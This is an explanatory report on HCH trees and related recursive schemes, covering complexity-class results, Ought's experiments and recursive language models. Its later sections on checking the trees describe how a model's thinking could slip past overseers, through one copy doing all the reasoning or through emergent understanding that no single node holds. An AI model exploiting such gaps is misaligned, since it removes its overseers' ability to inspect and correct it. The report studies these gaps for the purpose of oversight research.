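Agent pointers also assume that a node's mind can be saved and resumed several times from the same point. Christiano assumes a digital agent, which is easy to copy. A paid worker's mind can't be saved this way, so Ought again has different people continue from a written page. Each version of the page has its own label, such as @2, and when a message arrives for that label, any available worker reads that version and continues from there. The page has to contain enough information to put different workers in roughly comparable states of mind.

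The first worker might notice the English printer's address but record only "12 gallons". When the question about gallons arrives, another worker has to search the manual again and may reach a different conclusion. Different workers can also reply differently to the same message, which exact copies never do.

Workers also repeat work, as they do in the weak tree, because each new worker must read the conversation so far. At 250 words a minute and 100 words per exchange, reading it takes all of a worker's fifteen minutes after about 37 exchanges. Hiding older exchanges behind labels helps only if the worker can tell which ones to open.

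The loss is useful to Ought, which wanted to record how people reason so that a machine could eventually imitate them. This is easier if the page shows the information each person had. In its talk, Ought treats the human as a rule that turns one version of a page into one action, which should take a few minutes at most. If each page goes to a different person for a short time, nobody builds up knowledge of the problem that the record leaves out. The early trials did not meet this condition. Ought (2018) reported in July that it had tried Mosaic only informally, with a single user, who could remember the other pages in the tree. It planned a trial with about five people to see how much harder the work becomes when they are isolated.

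The difference between a resumed copy and a new worker matters most for learning. If each message gives an ideal node another day to work, a parent could send one copy a calculus textbook a chapter at a time, and after a hundred messages that copy would have studied for a hundred days. If a different worker takes each chapter, the last one has only a day to use all the notes from the others. Resuming one copy would therefore answer cousin_it's objection that nobody becomes fluent in calculus in a day, but it also raises the worry that the tree no longer needs to divide up its work.

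In the talk, Ought calls problems of this kind particularly challenging. A reader who reaches an exercise halfway through a mathematics textbook has already solved many easier ones and picked up habits of thought that are hard to put into words. Workers with fifteen minutes each would need a written substitute for that experience, and Ought was not sure how to produce one. Its first idea was to translate the relevant passages into detailed descriptions of their meaning, so that nodes could later ask whether one statement implies another.

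Good notes can replace some of what a person would remember. In Ought's Relay experiments, each programmer worked on a mathematical puzzle for ten minutes, then left notes and code for the next person. Most needed several attempts to get used to making a small contribution and helping the next person continue, instead of solving as much as they could. It helped to restate the problem in simpler terms, write tests for parts of the solution, and mark good next steps on a task list, though this used up some of the ten minutes. Inherited code sometimes had bugs, and programmers found it hard to be confident that a stranger's code had none.

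## What the additions do to computing power

Labels and follow-up messages make a tree more convenient to work in. They may also let it solve problems that a text-only tree could not solve with any amount of labour. Whether they do is a question for complexity theory, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by the time and memory they require. The theory deals with algorithms, so its results about HCH apply to a version in which an algorithm replaces the human.

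### Turing machines and four classes of problem

The theory's standard computer is the Turing machine, which Alan Turing described in 1936. Its memory is an endless tape of cells, each blank or containing a symbol. A head sits on one cell and is in one of a fixed number of states. At each step, the machine reads the symbol under the head and consults a table of rules, which gives the symbol to write there, the state to enter and the direction to move, if any. A Turing machine can carry out any known algorithm, though slowly.

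Suppose a machine has to decide whether a row of digits contains an even number of 1s. It starts on the leftmost digit in a state called "even". When it reads a 0, it erases it and moves right. When it reads a 1, it erases it, moves right and switches from "even" to "odd" or back. When it reaches a blank cell it stops, and it accepts (answers yes) if the state is "even". This is its run on 101:

| Time | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 |
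|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, head (even) | 0 | 1 | blank |
| 1 | blank | 0, head (odd) | 1 | blank |
| 2 | blank | blank | 1, head (odd) | blank |
| 3 | blank | blank | blank | blank, head (even) |

At the next step, the machine reads a blank in the state "even" and accepts.

Four classes of yes-or-no problems matter for HCH. As before, "polynomial" refers to growth with the length of the question.

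| Class | What a Turing machine needs to solve the problems in it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| P | A polynomial number of steps | Is this list in order? |
| PSPACE | A polynomial number of cells, for any length of time | Who wins from this position in Hex, on a board of any size? |
| EXP | At most 2 to a polynomial power steps | Who wins from this position in Go, on a board of any size? |
| R | A finite number of steps and cells, with no limit set in advance | Any problem that some algorithm always answers correctly |

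Each class contains the ones above it. PSPACE lies inside EXP because a machine with limited tape has a limited number of configurations, or combinations of state, head position and tape contents. A machine with ten states and 100 cells of 0s and 1s has about 10³³ of them. Repeating one would make it loop forever, so if it stops at all, it must do so within about 10³³ steps. Some problems lie outside R. The best known is the halting problem, the problem of deciding whether a given machine will ever stop, which no algorithm can solve.

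### Hubinger's assumptions

In *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, Hubinger replaces the human with an algorithm H that can solve exactly the problems in P. H can consult the model M, which takes only the time H needs to write the question and read the answer. M is trained to predict H's answers. For each question q, the penalty is −log of the probability that M assigns to H's answer, which is zero only if that probability is 1. The training distribution includes every possible question, so the average penalty can reach zero only if M(q) = H(q, M) for every q, which is the definition of HCH in symbols.

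Hubinger puts no limit on M's computing power. A proposal "accesses" a class if, for every problem in the class, H has a strategy under which every optimal M answers correctly. H doesn't have to be able to check the answer, and can rely on it only because M is optimal.

The results are lower bounds, so a proposal might be more powerful than its place on Hubinger's list suggests. His first list put plain imitation of H at P, weak HCH at PSPACE and strong HCH at R. Among other proposals, it put AI debate at PSPACE and a scheme called market making at EXP. Weak HCH later moved up to EXP.

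### Writing the whole tape into each question

A weak tree reaches PSPACE by having each node carry out one step of a Turing machine. For the row 101, the top node asks, "The state is even, the head is on a 1, there is nothing to its left and 01 to its right. What will the machine answer?" The node below looks up the rule, works out the next configuration and asks a node of its own about it. Each row of the table above is one node's question. The last node sees the machine accept and replies "accept", and every node above it passes the reply on.

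A node can write these questions because the machine uses only a polynomial amount of tape. Most of its work is copying.

These are also the only answers an optimal model can give. One step from the end, H sees the outcome directly, so M must answer that question correctly. H copies that answer to the question before it, so M must answer that one correctly too, and so on back to the start.

This tree has no branches. It is a single line of delegation, which for a machine with 100 cells could be 10³³ nodes long.

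### Asking about one cell at a time

A machine that runs for an exponential number of steps can fill an exponential number of cells, and no node has time to copy them all. A commenter on Hubinger's post noticed that a node can ask what a particular cell contains at a particular time, and whether the head is there, without describing the whole tape. The simplest approach is to combine the two into one question, "What is in cell *c* at time *t*?", whose answer includes the machine's state if the head is on that cell.

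The head moves at most one cell per step, so the answer depends only on cell *c* and its two neighbours one step earlier. To find out what is in cell 4 at time 3, a node asks about cells 3, 4 and 5 at time 2. The answers are "1, head (odd)", "blank" and "blank". Under the machine's rules, the head erases the 1, switches to "even" and moves right, so the node replies "blank, head (even)". A node asked about time 0 looks at the original input, so every question must include that input.

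These questions stay short because large numbers don't take many digits to write. After 2¹⁰⁰ steps, the time has only 31 digits, and the cell number has no more than 31 because the head can't have moved more than 2¹⁰⁰ cells. If the number of steps is 2 raised to a polynomial in the input length, the number of digits is also polynomial.

The top node needs to know where to find the verdict. It is easy to change a machine so that it returns to cell 1 before it accepts or rejects and then stays there. The top node works out a time by which the machine must have finished and asks what is in cell 1 at that time.

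Hubinger agreed that he had understated weak HCH. He already had a similar proof for market making and was adapting it. In his version, he numbers the cells by their distance from the head, so a node has to find out which way the head moved before it knows which cell to ask about. With fixed cell numbers, a node always asks the same three questions.

The tree is very wasteful because many of its calls repeat a question from another branch. The question about time 3 leads to three questions about time 2, nine about time 1 and 27 about time 0, which makes 40 calls including the first. Only 16 of these questions are distinct, because only one cell matters at time 3, three at time 2, five at time 1 and seven at time 0.

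| Steps back to time 0 | Calls, (3ᵗ⁺¹ − 1)/2 | Distinct questions, (*t* + 1)² |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 40 | 16 |
| 20 | 5,230,176,601 | 441 |

Caching would reduce the work to one call for each distinct question. Yang, Srebro and Li (2026), in *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning*, found the same effect in a closely related proof about language models. Their construction uses separate calls to find the machine's state, the head's position and the contents of a cell. Without caching, a run of *T* steps takes up to about 4ᵀ calls, which is doubly exponential if *T* is exponential. Caching brings the total back down to exponential. None of this affects Hubinger's result, because he assumes that training has already produced the ideal M.

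### Keeping the tape behind labels

With data pointers, a node can again ask about the whole configuration, however long the tape is. Its page contains the state, the symbol under the head, and two labels, one for the tape to the left and one for the tape to the right.

Hubinger stores the tape as doubly linked lists, in which each cell has a label for each of its neighbours, and Ought suggests the same structure. This doesn't fit well with immutable messages, because two neighbouring cells would each have to contain the other's label, and whichever one the system stored first would need a label that did not exist yet. But two one-way lists are enough, one for the cells to the left of the head and one for the cells to the right, each starting with the cell nearest the head.

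At time 1 in the example, a node's page would read "The state is odd, the symbol is 0, the left is #1 and the right is #2." The rule is to erase the 0, stay in "odd" and move right. The node opens #2 and finds "1, then #3". It then asks, "The state is odd, the symbol is 1, the left is [blank, then #1] and the right is #3. What will the machine answer?" The message in square brackets adds the erased cell to the front of the old left-hand list without changing anything already in storage. If a list is empty, the next cell is blank.

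The node does the same small amount of work whether the tape has ten cells or 10¹⁰⁰. In Hubinger's version, the node also copies the original question each time, but its work is still polynomial. The proof therefore no longer needs a limit on the machine's memory. Strong HCH can solve every problem in R, the class of problems solvable by a machine that always stops.

Ought had reached the same conclusion more informally. It noted that a scheme without a tree, in which each person passes notes to the next, is also universal once it has pointers. It suggested having the people interpret a simple programming language as an alternative to Turing machines.

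Agent pointers would be enough without data pointers, because a node can store data. For example, a node can send a fresh copy the message "Remember that this cell contains a 1 and that the next cell is @7" and get back @8. Any node with @8 can later ask what the cell contains and where to find the next one. Data pointers can also replace agent pointers if the human is an algorithm whose behaviour depends only on what it has read. A fresh node given a pointer to the record of an earlier conversation will then continue exactly as the earlier node would have. Either addition alone therefore gives a tree the same computing power as both together.

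### How far each tree can go

Hubinger did not prove upper bounds. This report derives them from his assumptions using standard arguments, provided that every chain of questions ends and that the amount each node can read or write is at most polynomial in the length of the original question.

In a text-only tree, this second condition limits the number of possible questions. With an alphabet of 30 characters and a limit of 100 characters per question, there are fewer than 10¹⁴⁸ questions. The number is exponential in the length limit, which is polynomial. An ordinary computer could list them all in a table and go through it repeatedly, filling in each answer that H can work out from the answers already there. Every pass fills in at least one more of the answers needed, so the job takes exponential time. Weak HCH therefore can't go beyond EXP, and Hubinger's second result is the best possible.

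The depth of the tree also affects what it can solve. If the number of levels has to be polynomial as well, a computer can work through a text-only tree one branch at a time, keeping only the pages between the top node and the node it is working on. That is a polynomial number of pages of polynomial length, so the tree can't solve anything outside PSPACE.

It can still solve everything in PSPACE, but not by the earlier strategy, because that strategy's single line of nodes may be exponentially long. Instead, a node can receive the question "What configuration will the machine reach 2ᵏ steps after this one?" It asks for the configuration after 2ᵏ⁻¹ steps, reads the answer, and then asks for the configuration 2ᵏ⁻¹ steps after that. At the bottom, a node carries out a single step. A tree with only *k* + 1 levels can therefore simulate 2ᵏ steps, which can cover an exponentially long run.

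If labels stand for the configurations, the same strategy works however much tape the machine uses. A tree with a polynomial number of levels can therefore simulate any machine that runs for exponential time, so it reaches EXP. It can't go further, because each node asks at most a polynomial number of questions, which makes the whole tree at most exponentially large. For example, if every node asks 100 questions and there are 100 levels below the top, the bottom level has 10²⁰⁰ nodes. A computer can do all of the tree's work in exponential time.

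With pointers and no limit on depth, the upper bound is R, because a computer can replay any tree that ends.

| | Polynomial number of levels | Any finite number of levels |
|---|---|---|
| Text-only messages | PSPACE | EXP |
| Messages with pointers | EXP | R |

The text-only row matches two theorems about alternating machines that Ashok Chandra, Dexter Kozen and Larry Stockmeyer published in 1981. An alternating machine is like a game in which two players take turns choosing the machine's next step, and it accepts if the first player can force it to accept. Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer proved that alternating machines with polynomial time can solve exactly the problems in PSPACE, and those with polynomial memory can solve exactly the problems in EXP. A text-only tree can play out such a game. Each node describes the two possible next positions to two children and asks each whether the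 first player can win from there. If it is the first player's turn, the node replies yes when either child says yes. If it is the second player's turn, it replies yes only when both do. The length of the page corresponds to the machine's memory, and the depth of the tree corresponds to its time.

Pointers add power in the right-hand column, since some problems in R have been proven to take more than exponential time. In the left-hand column, they add power only if PSPACE and EXP are different. Yang and colleagues describe this gap as "widely believed to be strict", but there is still no proof. P and EXP are known to be different, so PSPACE must differ from at least one of them. Widely held beliefs in this field can turn out to be wrong. Aaronson (2026) mentions in *Podcast about the Topic* that in October 2026 OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing conjecture that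 a standard kind of logic puzzle takes exponential time in the worst case. That result does not settle whether PSPACE equals EXP.

The condition that every chain of questions ends is also essential. Hubinger's definition only requires every optimal M to give the right answer, and an optimal M doesn't have to be computable. With pointers, this allows an odd strategy. A node receives a machine's configuration and has to say how many more steps the machine will take. If the machine has stopped, the node replies 0. Otherwise it carries out one step and asks the same question about the new configuration. If the answer is a number, it replies with that number plus one. If not, it replies "never".

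If the machine runs forever, no number can be a consistent answer, because the answers would have to fall by one at each step and reach 0 while the machine was still running. M must therefore answer "never". An optimal M would thus solve the halting problem, although a tree of people following this strategy would wait forever for an answer. The solution to Hubinger's equation matches the tree's result only when the tree ends.

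### How much one node can read

The difference between weak and strong HCH depends on what Hubinger means by a polynomial-time human. In his proofs, H's time is polynomial in the length of the original question given to the top node. He states the consequence directly only in his proof about market making, where H returns an empty reply to any question too long to read.

The limit disappears if each node instead gets time polynomial in the length of its own question, which might seem more natural. A node with a 1,000-symbol tape in its question has time to write a question with 1,001 symbols, and the node that receives it has time to write 1,002. Over enough levels, plain text can carry a tape of any length, so weak HCH reaches R without pointers.

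Ought's limit is stricter than Hubinger's, because its workers have fifteen minutes however long the original question is. A person can read only a limited amount of text in that time, so a text-only tree can handle only a finite set of questions, all of them short. With pointers, the tree still reaches R, because each node needs only one symbol, a state and a few labels. The workers would have to know the rules of one universal machine, a Turing machine that can run any program stored on its tape.

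| Time that each node has | Text only, any number of levels | With pointers, any number of levels |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed amount | A finite list of short questions | R |
| Polynomial in the original question | EXP | R |
| Polynomial in its own question | R | R |

The right-hand column does not change. Pointers remove the effect of a limit on how much one node can read, so they help most when that limit is tight. The limit is very tight for real people, so the difference between EXP and R probably understates how much pointers would help them. Ought's text-only tree cannot sort a long list, even though sorting is well inside P.

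### The same results for language models

Language models face a similar limit, because a model can only consider the text in its context window. The recursive model of Yang and colleagues is close to weak HCH with a language model in place of the human. The model can write a call that opens a separate context containing only a subquestion. When this child context produces an answer, the system adds it to the parent's context and discards the rest of the child's work.

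Local space is the length of the longest single context, and global space is the total length of all the contexts open at once. If local space grows polynomially with the length of the question, a model that writes one continuous transcript can solve only problems in P, one that periodically summarizes its transcript and discards the original can reach PSPACE, and one with unlimited recursion can reach EXP. The proofs show that suitable models exist by building the rules of a Turing machine into a small, idealized transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. They do not show that training would find such a model.

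Yang and colleagues show that a single level of calls is enough to solve any problem in PSPACE, whereas an HCH tree with a fixed number of levels can solve only problems in P. In their basic model, the system removes each subquestion from the parent's context when it makes the call. A child can return the beginning of the next call, which the parent then completes. The parent can therefore start an exponential number of children, one after another, while its context stays short. A node in HCH has only polynomial time, so it can ask only a polynomial number of questions, and with a fixed number of levels the whole tree is polynomial in size.

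Yang and colleagues also prove that no recursive system can do better than their simple one, even if it has a more complicated program to manage the calls. Their theorem counts everything that a call stores against its local limit, so it doesn't contradict the result for strong HCH, where nodes use labels to reach a store of texts that can grow without limit. They acknowledge that if the answer is hidden somewhere in a long document, recursion by itself doesn't help until the relevant passage is in the model's context.

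*Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) describes a system that deals with this problem. It keeps the user's prompt outside the context window and gives the model a "symbolic handle" to it, much like a data pointer. The model can write code that searches or divides the prompt, and can call itself on the pieces. The paper contrasts this with a system that also has subcalls and code but first loads the entire prompt into its context, so the size of the window still limits it.

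*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) describes both kinds of scheme in a common framework. The system keeps a record of everything the model has written, and a separate rule selects the part that the model sees before it writes the next word. In a recursive model, the rule selects the context of the current call. Other rules might select the latest few pages, a summary or the results of a search. In these terms, pointers let a node select some of what it sees, which a node in weak HCH cannot do.

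Other recent work supports the idea that the added power comes from external storage. *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (2026) proves that a fixed transformer with limited numerical precision cannot simulate every Turing machine, but that an agent running such transformers in a loop, with a memory and simple tools, can. *When Does Tool Use Increase the Expressive Power of Finite-Precision Recurrent Models?* (2026) finds that one very simple tool is enough for recurrent networks, as long as the tool's memory can grow without limit. The paper has to define its tools carefully, because even a tool with a small memory could do a lot of hidden computing while loading the input or processing a long command. Pointers in HCH need the same care, because if opening a label could trigger a calculation, the result would no longer measure what the humans contribute.

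Universality is also easy to achieve. *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding* (2026) shows that existing language models become universal computers when a system feeds their outputs back to them in a chain. The same is true of untrained models with random weights. According to the paper, training provides a way to direct the computation in ordinary language. A network can be universal without being able to answer any question, so strong HCH's place in R is weak evidence that it would answer questions well.

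### What the proofs show about real systems

In the comments on Hubinger's post, DanielFilan argued that the results are bad news for these proposals. At their optimum, he wrote, the recursive proposals would solve problems outside P, but nobody can build a machine that does this in practice, so no real system can reach the optimum. If the arguments for the safety of these proposals are only about optimal models, they don't show that the models people would actually train are safe.

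DanielFilan noted that his argument assumes P doesn't contain PSPACE, which is unproved. The later result for weak HCH removes the need for this assumption, because EXP is known to be larger than P. Another commenter objected to his premise about machines, pointing out that laptops can run algorithms for problems outside P, which just become hopelessly slow as the questions get longer. The argument still holds if it is about questions of every length, since any real model will fall short of the optimum on long enough questions. But it doesn't establish whether the model falls short on the questions people want to ask.

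Summarizing the post for his Alignment Newsletter, Rohin Shah thought that DanielFilan was reading the proofs too literally. Shah took the polynomial-time algorithm as an analogy for a human. On that reading, the first premise means that nobody can build a machine that solves problems a human can't, which is much less plausible. He also thought that P was a poor description of what people can do. Multiplication is in P, but he could not multiply a trillion numbers. He could solve a logic puzzle with fewer than ten clauses, even though the general problem is one of the standard hard ones. Complexity classes describe how the work grows as the question gets longer, whereas people have a fixed amount of time and attention.

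Shah still saw some value in knowing what happens at the optimum. He compared it to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. There, he trusts an algorithm more if it provably reaches the best policy under ideal conditions, even though those conditions never hold in practice.

But he found Hubinger's proofs less convincing than the original one for debate, because they work by simulating Turing machines, and he did not expect any of the schemes to work that way. In the debate proof, two AI systems narrow their disagreement to a point a judge can check, which is how people hope real debates would work.

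This criticism applies strongly to HCH. In every strategy above, a node looks up a rule and copies some symbols, which a clerk who didn't understand the question could do just as well. These strategies also use people very inefficiently. In the ten-level tree that Christiano and cousin_it discussed, the billion people at the bottom could advance a Turing machine by a billion steps if each carried out one, but a laptop can do the same in seconds.

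Hubinger replied that he had made the assumptions he needed for the proofs to work. He thought it was reasonable to read the proofs as "something like analogies" that give a sense of how powerful the proposals are in theory. He accepted that arguments about the optimum don't automatically carry over to real models, but he thought this meant researchers need guarantees that also hold for models that fall short of the optimum, and did not agree that it counts against the proposals.

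Another commenter used an example to suggest that complexity classes may have little to do with why people want advanced AI. Suppose people have no good way to estimate the efficiency of a wind turbine, and an AI system invents a method and runs it. The problem was in P all along, and people just hadn't found the algorithm. Hubinger's strategies require somebody to first supply the rules of a machine that solves the problem, so the proofs don't address whether a tree of people could discover those rules.

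## What a checker can see in each version

Hubinger's proofs assume the model is already optimal, so they never require anyone to check an answer. Real trees contain mistakes, and somebody has to find them. The obvious way is to look at what the person at each node saw and did, one node at a time, and judge whether they did their job. How much the checker must read depends on what the messages can contain.

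### One old letter

Suppose a museum owns a letter dated May 1843, in which the writer describes waiting for a friend at the railway station in Marley. The museum asks a tree whether the letter could be genuine. A history of the town contains these sentences: "The railway reached Marley in 1842. Trains did not stop there until the station opened in 1846." The letter must therefore be fake, or at least misdated. But one node gets the date of the station wrong, and the tree replies that the letter could be genuine.

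In weak HCH, the top node's question includes the line from the letter and the two sentences from the history. The node asks a child "When did the station at Marley open?" and copies the two sentences into the subquestion. It reads the answer, "1842", and sends its reply. A checker reads the question, the subquestion, the answer and the reply. These come to about 100 words and are everything the node saw. The checker can see that the child misread the passage and that the top node accepted the answer without rereading the passage.

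Further down a tree, a node can answer its question perfectly even though the question was the wrong one to ask, in which case the mistake is on the parent's page. In the comments on Christiano's original post, Vaniver suggested passing down the whole chain of questions above a node, which would help a checker as well as the node. With ten levels and 30 words per question, the chain adds at most 300 words. Vaniver also suggested that a node could reply that it didn't know how to make progress. With that option available, a checker can fault a node for guessing.

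With data pointers, the top node's page reads "Could letter #1 be genuine, according to town history #2?" The node asks when the station in #1 opened, according to #2, and receives #3. It asks whether #3 is earlier than the date on #1, reads "Yes" and replies that the letter could be genuine. This page is shorter than the weak tree's, and every step on it is sensible. To find the mistake, the checker has to open #3, see "1842", and go to the child's page. The child opened page 212 of the history, which ends with the sentence about the railway reaching Marley, but did not open page 213.

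So the checker has to open a page that no node opened. Even a perfect record of the tree's actions would not contain that page. Page 213 is still there because nothing in the store ever changes, but the checker has to think to look for it in a 400-page book.

With agent pointers, the checker also needs to see the earlier conversation. Suppose a cautious top node asks the child a follow-up, "Is that the station in the letter?", and the child replies, "Yes, there was only one." The checker can't judge this reply without the first exchange and the pages the child had read by then. In a conversation of 100 exchanges, a fresh checker for each reply would have to read one exchange for the first reply, two for the second and so on, for a total of 5,050. If each exchange is 100 words, the checkers would read 505,000 words to check a 10,000-word conversation. A single checker could read it once from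 start to finish, but would pick up the same impressions as the node, including any false ones.

With shared memory that any node can overwrite, the nodes might keep a common list of dates. A node in another branch, which is studying goods traffic, writes "Marley: 1842", the correct date for goods traffic. The top node reads the entry and replies that the letter could be genuine. An hour later a third node changes the entry to 1846. A checker who then looks at the list finds the date the top node needed and wrongly concludes that the top node misread it.

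The checker therefore needs every version of the entry and the time of every reading and writing. Without those times, two nodes that took three steps each could have done so in any of 20 orders, and two that took ten steps each in any of 184,756. A log shows which order happened, but not whether the node studying goods traffic did its job. To decide that, the checker has to find out who else used the entry and what they took it to mean. Ought's objection to changes with distant effects therefore applies to checking too.

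| Messages can contain | To judge the top node, the checker opens | To find the mistake, the checker also opens |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | Its page | Nothing |
| Data pointers | Its page and the labels that bear on its reply | The child's page, page 212, and page 213, which no node opened |
| Data and agent pointers | The same, and every earlier exchange with the child | The same, and whatever the child had read before each reply |
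| Text and labels, with a shared list | Its page and the list as it stood at that moment | Every version of the entry, its writer's purpose and its other readers |

The comparison makes the weak tree look a little better than it is, because someone had already picked out the two sentences that mattered. Without that help, each page would have had to contain the whole book. Text-only trees are easy to check partly because they can only handle small tasks.

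### When one node does all the thinking

Follow-up messages raise a different problem for checking. Harth objected that in strong HCH they may remove the small steps a checker was supposed to look at. This objection depends only on the ability to consult a node again, so it would hold even if messages could not contain pointers.

The objection is about training, in which each new model, A*ₖ*₊₁, learns to imitate the human H working with the current one, A*ₖ*. A checker can see only the top level of the tree, where H may actually divide a question and hand out the parts. People can only guess what happens below that, inside A*ₖ*. They suppose the model divides problems too, because it learned by imitating an earlier top level.

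Suppose A*ₖ* is already better than H at the task. H may have nothing to add as a manager, and could give the entire question to one copy of A*ₖ* and keep asking that copy until it finished. The top level would then not divide the problem, and the lower levels were expected to divide problems only because they imitate the top level. There would be no reason left to think that any part of the scheme uses factored cognition. The scheme would consist of A*ₖ*, which has a long time to think, overseeing A*ₖ*₊₁, which has much less time.

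The undivided thinking behind a reply grows exponentially with each round of training. If H sends 20 messages to the same copy in every round, a single reply after five rounds stands for 20⁵, or 3.2 million, consecutive replies from the first model.

Harth accepted that this scheme might also be workable. But it would lose the safety that draws some people to factored cognition, and they would need some way to discourage H from working like this. Harth concluded that follow-up messages introduce a range of possible schemes that trade security for capability to different degrees, so they are not a straightforward improvement to HCH.

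A person in weak HCH can do something similar by handing the whole question to a single child, together with notes on the work so far. The notes have to be written out, so a checker can read them. An agent pointer makes the notes unnecessary.

Harth raised one possible remedy, telling H not to do it. This might work, because the model learns to imitate whatever H does, including obeying the instruction. But it is hard to decide what the instruction should forbid. "Are those US gallons?" is a harmless clarification and "Carry on" is not, but "What would you try next?" could be either. If the rule were never to give a child the whole question, H could follow it and still give the child 99% of the question. A stricter rule would forbid more of the follow-ups that made strong HCH attractive, which is the trade-off Harth described.

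A cap on the number of messages a node can receive would be easier to enforce. Harth does not propose this, and H could get around it. When a node is about to reach its limit, H can ask it for a summary and give the summary to a fresh copy. The same line of thought then continues, although a checker can at least read the summary.

The cap may also greatly limit how much progress a person can make. In later work on the limits of HCH, Harth modelled progress on a hard problem by assuming that each answered subquestion adds a fixed fraction *c* to what the person already understands, since people who understand more ask better questions. After *t* subquestions, their progress has multiplied by (1 + *c*)*ᵗ*. If *c* is 10%, ten subquestions multiply it by 2.6 and a hundred multiply it by about 13,800, although the conversation a checker must read is only ten times longer with a hundred subquestions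 than with ten. Harth warned that real progress comes in jumps and is far less predictable, but if the model is even roughly right, a low cap greatly reduces ability while sparing the checker only a modest amount of reading.

The ability being given up may not exist. In the same work, Harth doubted that HCH would be superintelligent and thought strong HCH would fix only one of HCH's weaknesses, the lack of context in subtrees. These doubts probably don't conflict with the earlier worry about one copy doing everything, because they are about people with a fixed total amount of time, such as half an hour each, while the worry is about a copy that gets more time with every message.

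The remaining remedy is Ought's arrangement for real workers, which keeps all of a node's state on a written page and gives each new message to a different person. Ought was not responding to Harth, but the arrangement is a partial answer because a checker can now read everything that can influence a later reply. However, one page could still go through three million steps without anybody dividing the problem, which would leave a long-running thinker with a written record. Ought also wants to limit the size of the part of the page that a worker sees. Most of a long record would then have to go behind labels, and the checker would again have to decide which ones to open.

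### Letting the tree inspect itself

Even in the weak tree, checking one node at a time can miss failures. Ought worries that as a tree grows, it may fail even though everyone in it does their best with what they can see and makes no apparent mistake. No one would notice the failure because no one sees the whole tree.

The Turing machine strategies are an extreme case. A checker could confirm on every page that each person applied the rule correctly, without knowing what the program was for. *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* argues that this matters for safety. An agent's alignment applies to what the agent understands, so if a large group of agents understands something that its members don't, the group does not inherit their alignment. The paper compares this to John Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment in which a person who knows no Chinese answers questions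 in Chinese by following rules. The room as a whole may understand Chinese, but the person inside can't use that understanding to order the food they like.

Ought addresses failures that nobody can see locally with a command called "reflect". A node that uses it receives a label for the entire tree of pages, which other nodes can open and ask about like any other stored text. In one of Ought's examples, a node asks how much of the budget went on each kind of operation. In another, it asks whether any part of the tree explicitly searched through more than a million possibilities, and learns that the largest search covered 220.

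The label can also cover the pages above the node. A child that doesn't know which unit its parent wants could then look up what the parent is working on instead of asking. This would remove the need for some follow-up messages and avoid part of Harth's problem. Ought notes that this works only if the people in the tree write nearly all of their thinking on their pages.

Ought was not confident that a tree could make good use of the command. One person can read only a small part of a large computation, so understanding the whole is a hard problem that many people have to solve in pieces. If the tree could solve it, it could find out why it fails at other hard problems and correct the cause. But it may fail at this problem for the same reason it fails at the others. Ought called this a possible bootstrapping issue, since the tree might need the ability to reflect in order to acquire it.

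How serious this is depends on the question. Finding the largest search is easy to divide up. Each node opens one page, asks its children for the largest search on the pages below, and replies with the highest number. In the museum's tree, the same method would find every page that relied on the answer "1842", but it would not reveal that page 213 mattered. To notice that, somebody has to ask whether a railway can reach a town before its station opens, and no procedure for going through pages one by one supplies that question.

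William Saunders, an AI safety researcher, and Wei Dai, who commented on many of Christiano's proposals, met a similar difficulty when discussing how a tree could learn from its errors. They imagined a tree that translates an ambiguous sentence and chooses the wrong meaning. One large subtree estimated how likely meaning A was, and another did the same for meaning B. When a user complains, it is hard to tell which of the pages was at fault.

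Saunders suggested starting at the top, where the right answer is now known. A node would ask how each answer it received should have been different to improve the final answer, and the nodes one level down would then do the same. Each page needs attention once, so a pass takes about as much work as the original run, though it might take several passes. Wei Dai replied that the node itself may be at fault, rather than any answer it received, and that several different changes might each have produced the right translation. Wei Dai also pointed out that a programmer fixing translation software can look at a half-finished result and notice that it sounds wrong, which no node can do if every node sees only fragments.

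Christiano expected to handle a failure by adding it to a store of past experience and relying on the process that consults the store to do better next time, rather than by repairing the tree this way. That makes it less important to find the page that caused the failure, but whoever checks the tree must then also check how it uses the store.

All of this assumes that there are pages to inspect. The ideal tree has them, but iterated amplification replaces each subtree with a model that answers directly. After training, "reflect" could show only H's own page and the model's replies to it. A checker could ask the model to write out the steps a tree would have taken, but would then have to find out whether those steps played any part in producing its answer.

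### Bob, the table and the manual

If inspection after the fact has these limits, much depends on what people do beforehand. One reply to the Chinese Room argument was that the nodes' good intentions establish only that no node is trying to sabotage the tree, and that the rest of the safety has to come from thinking carefully in advance about how the nodes should act. Saunders developed this idea by describing three ways to picture the human in HCH, each with its own reason to expect safety.

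In the picture Saunders called Mechanical Turk, after Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, the human is a hired worker named Bob. Bob receives a question of reasonable length, thinks briefly, sends subquestions to other workers and combines their answers. He means well and thinks in human concepts, and the workers write to each other in ordinary language, which others can monitor. Saunders thought these features were an incomplete reason to hope that the whole tree would reason in ways people recognize. He would find it hard to trust such a tree as it grew, because the workers might hand control to some unsafe process, on purpose or by accident.

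In the Lookup Table picture, a table replaces Bob as the "human" in the tree. A safety research team led by Alice writes down 100 million possible questions that it believes cover all human reasoning. For each question, it also writes the subquestions to ask and some simple code for combining the answers. The reason to trust the table is the team's work, including its knowledge of safety, its proofs and its demonstrations.

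The Overseer's Manual brings Bob back in place of a table that would be too large to write. Alice's team writes a manual on how to divide up questions while keeping the system corrigible, which roughly means helpful and open to correction. Bob studies and applies it, and the team monitors his work after running many experiments with people like him. Saunders compared this to translation. Nobody could list the German for every possible ten-word English sentence, but you can train a person to translate any of them.

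Saunders described nodes that take one question and return one answer. Letting nodes keep state affects the table most, because a node's action can then depend on every message it has received. With 100 million possible messages, there are 10¹⁶ possible pairs after the second message and 10²⁴ combinations after the third. Even the original table, with one entry per message, was barely feasible, since checking it at one minute per entry would take more than 800 working years.

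Ought describes a way around this as part of meta-execution. When a node would normally act, the system instead asks a whole tree, "What action should we take in context #1?" The label "#1" points to the node's state, and the reply contains an action and an updated state. One entry in the table can then serve for every history, so Alice's team could in principle finish checking the table. But the team would have checked only the rules for handling a state, not the states the tree builds up when it runs.

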